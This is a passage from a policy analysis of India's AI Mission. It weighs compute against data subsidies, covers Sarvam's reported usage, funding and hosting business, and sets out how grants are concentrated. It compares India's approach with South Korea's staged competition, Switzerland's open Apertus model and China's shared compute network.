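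**Some argue that India is shorter of training text than of chips.** Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE, the Indian Institute of Science's research arm, told Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) asks whether each thing the Mission pays for would happen without public money. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year whatever India does, but that nobody else will collect data on India's dialects.

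The Mission mostly subsidises chip rental, so Sahdev is wrong that it has bought a great many chips, but his test is still a good one. The datasets platform gets 1.9% of the planned budget and computing gets 44%. A published collection of Santali recordings would help every later developer, while an hour of GPU time helps only the team that uses it. But falling prices do little to help a team that needs chips now, and building models also produces data. BharatGen had to scan and clean a great deal of Hindi text to train Param-1.

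By August 2026, Nilekani was arguing that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised" and that value moves to applications, as quoted in IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). His emphasis had changed since 2024, when he wanted India to spend its money on computing infrastructure and an AI cloud. Carnegie India found in July that the wider debate also mostly favoured applications.

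Sushant Sachdeva, a researcher at OpenAI, takes a middle position, favouring models for Indian languages over large general ones, according to Storyboard18's *India should prioritise Indic AI models over foundational ones, says OpenAI researcher* (2026). OpenAI sells the kind of model he advises India not to build. Google sells such models too, but Manish Gupta, who ran its research in India, publicly disagreed with Nilekani.

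Applications may well be worth more, but a profitable tutoring app can find investors without a subsidy, while a Bodo-language model probably cannot. Kapoor and Saad add that India's late start, which the Survey treats partly as an advantage, now limits domestic development. The Survey acknowledges that current model-building yields "valuable process knowledge", and warns that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*.

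Opponents mainly object to pursuing frontier models, while supporters mainly defend modest models for Indian languages, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Their real disagreement is over the plans for trillion-parameter models. Sarvam intends to use its trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity, biology and manufacturing, so the language argument hardly applies to it. The case for spending public money on that model would have to rest on security or on the skills its builders gain.

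### Who uses the Indian models

Most of the evidence of use comes from Sarvam, which gave its figures in *Announcing Series B* (2026), a funding announcement of 15 June. The table also includes projects from Dhruvaraj and others from official and company statements.

| Service or project | Reported scale | Who reports it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvaad, Sarvam's calls and chats | Over 2 million interactions a day | Sarvam | Working |
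| Sarvam's models, through its programming interface | 10 million requests a day | Sarvam | Working |
| Calls to farmers for the agriculture ministry | 17 million farmers | Sarvam | Data collected |
| Aadhaar voice services | 10 languages | Dhruvaraj | Working |
| Samvaad at the insurer SBI Life | 80 million customers, 350,000 distributors | Dhruvaraj | Being introduced |
| Data centre in Odisha, with HCLTech | $1.5 billion | Dhruvaraj | Partnership announced |
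| AI park in Tamil Nadu | ₹10,000 crore | State government and Sarvam | Memorandum signed, January 2026 |
| BharatGen's MahaGPT, for Maharashtra | No figure | BharatGen | Pilot, February 2026 |

Sarvam's voice agents collected data from 17 million farmers, but this does not show that those farmers chose to use an Indian assistant. SBI Life's 80 million customers are the people the service might eventually reach. The two state projects are plans for buildings and computers and do not show that a state government uses an Indian model.

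Sarvam's numbers may be accurate, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. Sarvam said in June that Samvaad's use had doubled in two months to over two million a day, yet it gave the same figure at its developer conference in July. It may have reused the June figure.

The identity authority, UIDAI, is Sarvam's most important public customer. Neither NVIDIA, which described Sarvam's service for UIDAI in February, nor Dhruvaraj gives the number of calls or the share of problems the service resolves. An independent assessment would be especially useful because Saurabh Vijay now runs both UIDAI and the IndiaAI Mission, which funds Sarvam. UIDAI was using Sarvam's technology before he took over the Mission.

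Dhruvaraj reports that the research company Sensor Tower estimated monthly users in India in May 2026 at 330 million for ChatGPT, 229 million for Gemini and 72.3 million for Claude. Sarvam's announcement gives no user count for Indus, its rival to these foreign chat assistants. Indians spent about ₹62 crore on the Claude app between April and June, more than Sarvam's revenue of ₹45.1 crore in the year to March.

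The government credits the Mission with 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions by August, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Those totals don't show demand for Indian models, since a deployed solution could run on a foreign one.

### What investors have paid for

Sarvam raised $234 million in the first part of its 2026 round, at a $1.5 billion valuation, with HCLTech committing $150 million of that amount. NVIDIA added $75 million in August, bringing the round to about $309 million. Tracxn reports a higher total for the year, $345 million in two rounds. It may have included some earlier money, since its total is close to Dhruvaraj's figure of $349 million for all of Sarvam's funding since 2023.

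Tracxn links the investment to the US order of 12 June against Anthropic, noting that Sarvam raised money twice in the following eight weeks. But Sarvam announced the first part three days after the order, and HCLTech is very unlikely to have negotiated a $150 million investment in that time. The order may have encouraged NVIDIA, or investors who joined later.

The valuation is about 310 times Sarvam's revenue in the year to March. Revenue had grown thirtyfold from ₹1.5 crore the year before, so investors were paying for growth they expected to continue.

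Sarvam earns its money from calls, document processing and access to models on its own servers, while anyone can download the 30B and 105B free. It has about 2,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. Hosting could soon bring in more than everything else Sarvam sold last year. In November it was processing 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. At the blended price of its own 105B, ₹13.75 per million tokens, that volume would bring in:

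450,000 × ₹13.75 ≈ ₹62 lakh a day, or about ₹226 crore a year

That is five times last year's revenue, though the DeepSeek price may differ and repeated prompts usually get a discount.

Sarvam's move into hosting does not show that models are a bad business, since OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to models. Awkwardly, though, much of the traffic goes to a model Sarvam did not build. If that continues, Sarvam's own models will serve mainly to win customers for calls and other services. The government has accepted the arrangement. It denied that Sarvam had misused the Mission's support and said the company's commercial services were separate, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

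Sarvam's fundraising also weakens the case for giving it more public money. Sarvam had much less to show when the Mission helped it, more than a year before the 2026 round, and that help may have helped attract investors. Sarvam can now pay for its own GPUs. Business Standard reports that other companies building AI for Indian languages raised only $54 million between them in 2026, including $4.2 million for Gnani. The Mission awarded BharatGen about $105 million, nearly twice the companies' combined total.

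### A few large grants or many small ones

By October 2026 most of the Mission's computing subsidy had gone to a few model-builders. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals on the Mission's portal:

| Recipients | Subsidy committed (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model builders (16 approvals) | 1,058 | 83% |
| Government departments and state-owned companies | About 159 | 12.5% |
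| Start-ups and all others | About 47 | 3.7% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | 10 | 0.8% |

(The third row is the remainder after subtracting the other three.) The Takshashila Institution reported a similar share in February, more than 85% of over ₹1,100 crore "disbursed". IndiaAI had received less than half that sum for all its work by then, so most of the subsidy must have been promised but not yet paid.

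Some researchers received only ₹18, which the two writers compare to the price of a packet of biscuits. That is exactly 40% of ₹45, the hourly rate for an L4, the Mission's cheapest Nvidia chip, so those researchers probably booked a single hour to try the system. The small amount may reflect how little researchers ask for more than how much IndiaAI refuses.

Hari Balaji of EY India defends concentration, arguing that "scale compounds disproportionately in the world of frontier models". Published scaling laws suggest the opposite for a model's basic accuracy. In DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, ten times as much computing reduced the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by only about 30%, and the next tenfold increase reduced it by a smaller absolute amount.

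A better argument for a few large grants is that a finished model can serve everyone, so one good model is worth more to the country than ten poor ones. Some work also needs thousands of linked chips, which a tenth of the cluster may not provide.

Subbarao proposes spreading GPUs more widely because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. He also told Singh that India is short of people who can design new model architectures, curate data and study how models work internally. Small grants to many laboratories would train more of these people than one large grant to a company.

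India does not have to choose between model teams and researchers at present, because so much of the shared computing pool is idle. At a 40% subsidy, the researchers' ₹10 crore pays for about 190 H100s running for a year. Ten times as much, about 2% of the planned computing budget, would pay for about 1,900, far fewer than the number idle in March. The model teams do compete for large linked clusters and the newest chips, but a student fine-tuning a small model needs neither.

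Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame the government for backing chosen companies without building an industry, and they distrust committees that hand out a scarce resource. They would judge policy by the number and variety of firms working on chips, data, security and applications. Their main example is AI security, which few Indian start-ups work on even though criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and answers taken from AI hosting companies for around $1,000 per terabyte. Some of these contain passwords and details of banks' systems.

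The gap is real, but the grants to Sarvam and BharatGen did not obviously cause it. A security start-up needs customers and early investors more than it needs GPUs. The Mission's ₹1,942 crore for start-up finance was meant to help such firms. The slow start of that funding is better evidence for the two writers' complaint than the share of GPUs that went to model-builders.

### How South Korea, Switzerland and China do it

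In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete in a programme of about 530 billion won ($390 million), with a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. It planned to assess the teams every six months and keep only the best two by 2027. In January 2026 it dropped the AI arm of the games company NC. It also dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. It later added another team.

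LG's K-EXAONE led that first assessment. It scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 18 for Sarvam's 105B on the same version, although LG's model has more than twice as many parameters. India's call for proposals set neither a target score nor a rule on foreign components. The Korean method spreads money among teams at first and then concentrates it, which addresses part of the disagreement between Balaji and Subbarao. But it also gives teams a reason to train for the test, and six months leaves little time to try anything unusual.

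Switzerland chose a single public project, the language model Apertus. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. The universities' governing body provided about 20 million francs, and the training ran on a supercomputer the state already owned. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

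The larger Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours to train on up to 4,096 chips, the same number India granted Sarvam for six months. It came close to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then a year old, on general language tests, but it is far weaker than Sarvam's 105B at mathematics. Switzerland paid for an open model, so researchers can examine what went into it. Nobody outside Sarvam can do that with the 105B, although Indian taxpayers helped pay for it.

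China has concentrated on sharing scarce chips. Palit and Kaur describe a network led by a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, with Huawei, that links AI computing centres and supercomputers and allocates their time like a public utility. It combines different kinds of chips, which helps China cope with American export controls. India's portal also brings 15 suppliers together on one website, but each still runs its own machines. A shared system for moving jobs between them could let small users run jobs on idle chips, though it would not create the single large cluster that a trillion-parameter model needs.

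South Korea's regular assessments would be the easiest of these ideas for India to copy. Most of BharatGen's award was still unpaid in February 2026, and MeitY could make any remaining payments depend on how BharatGen's models perform in independent tests.
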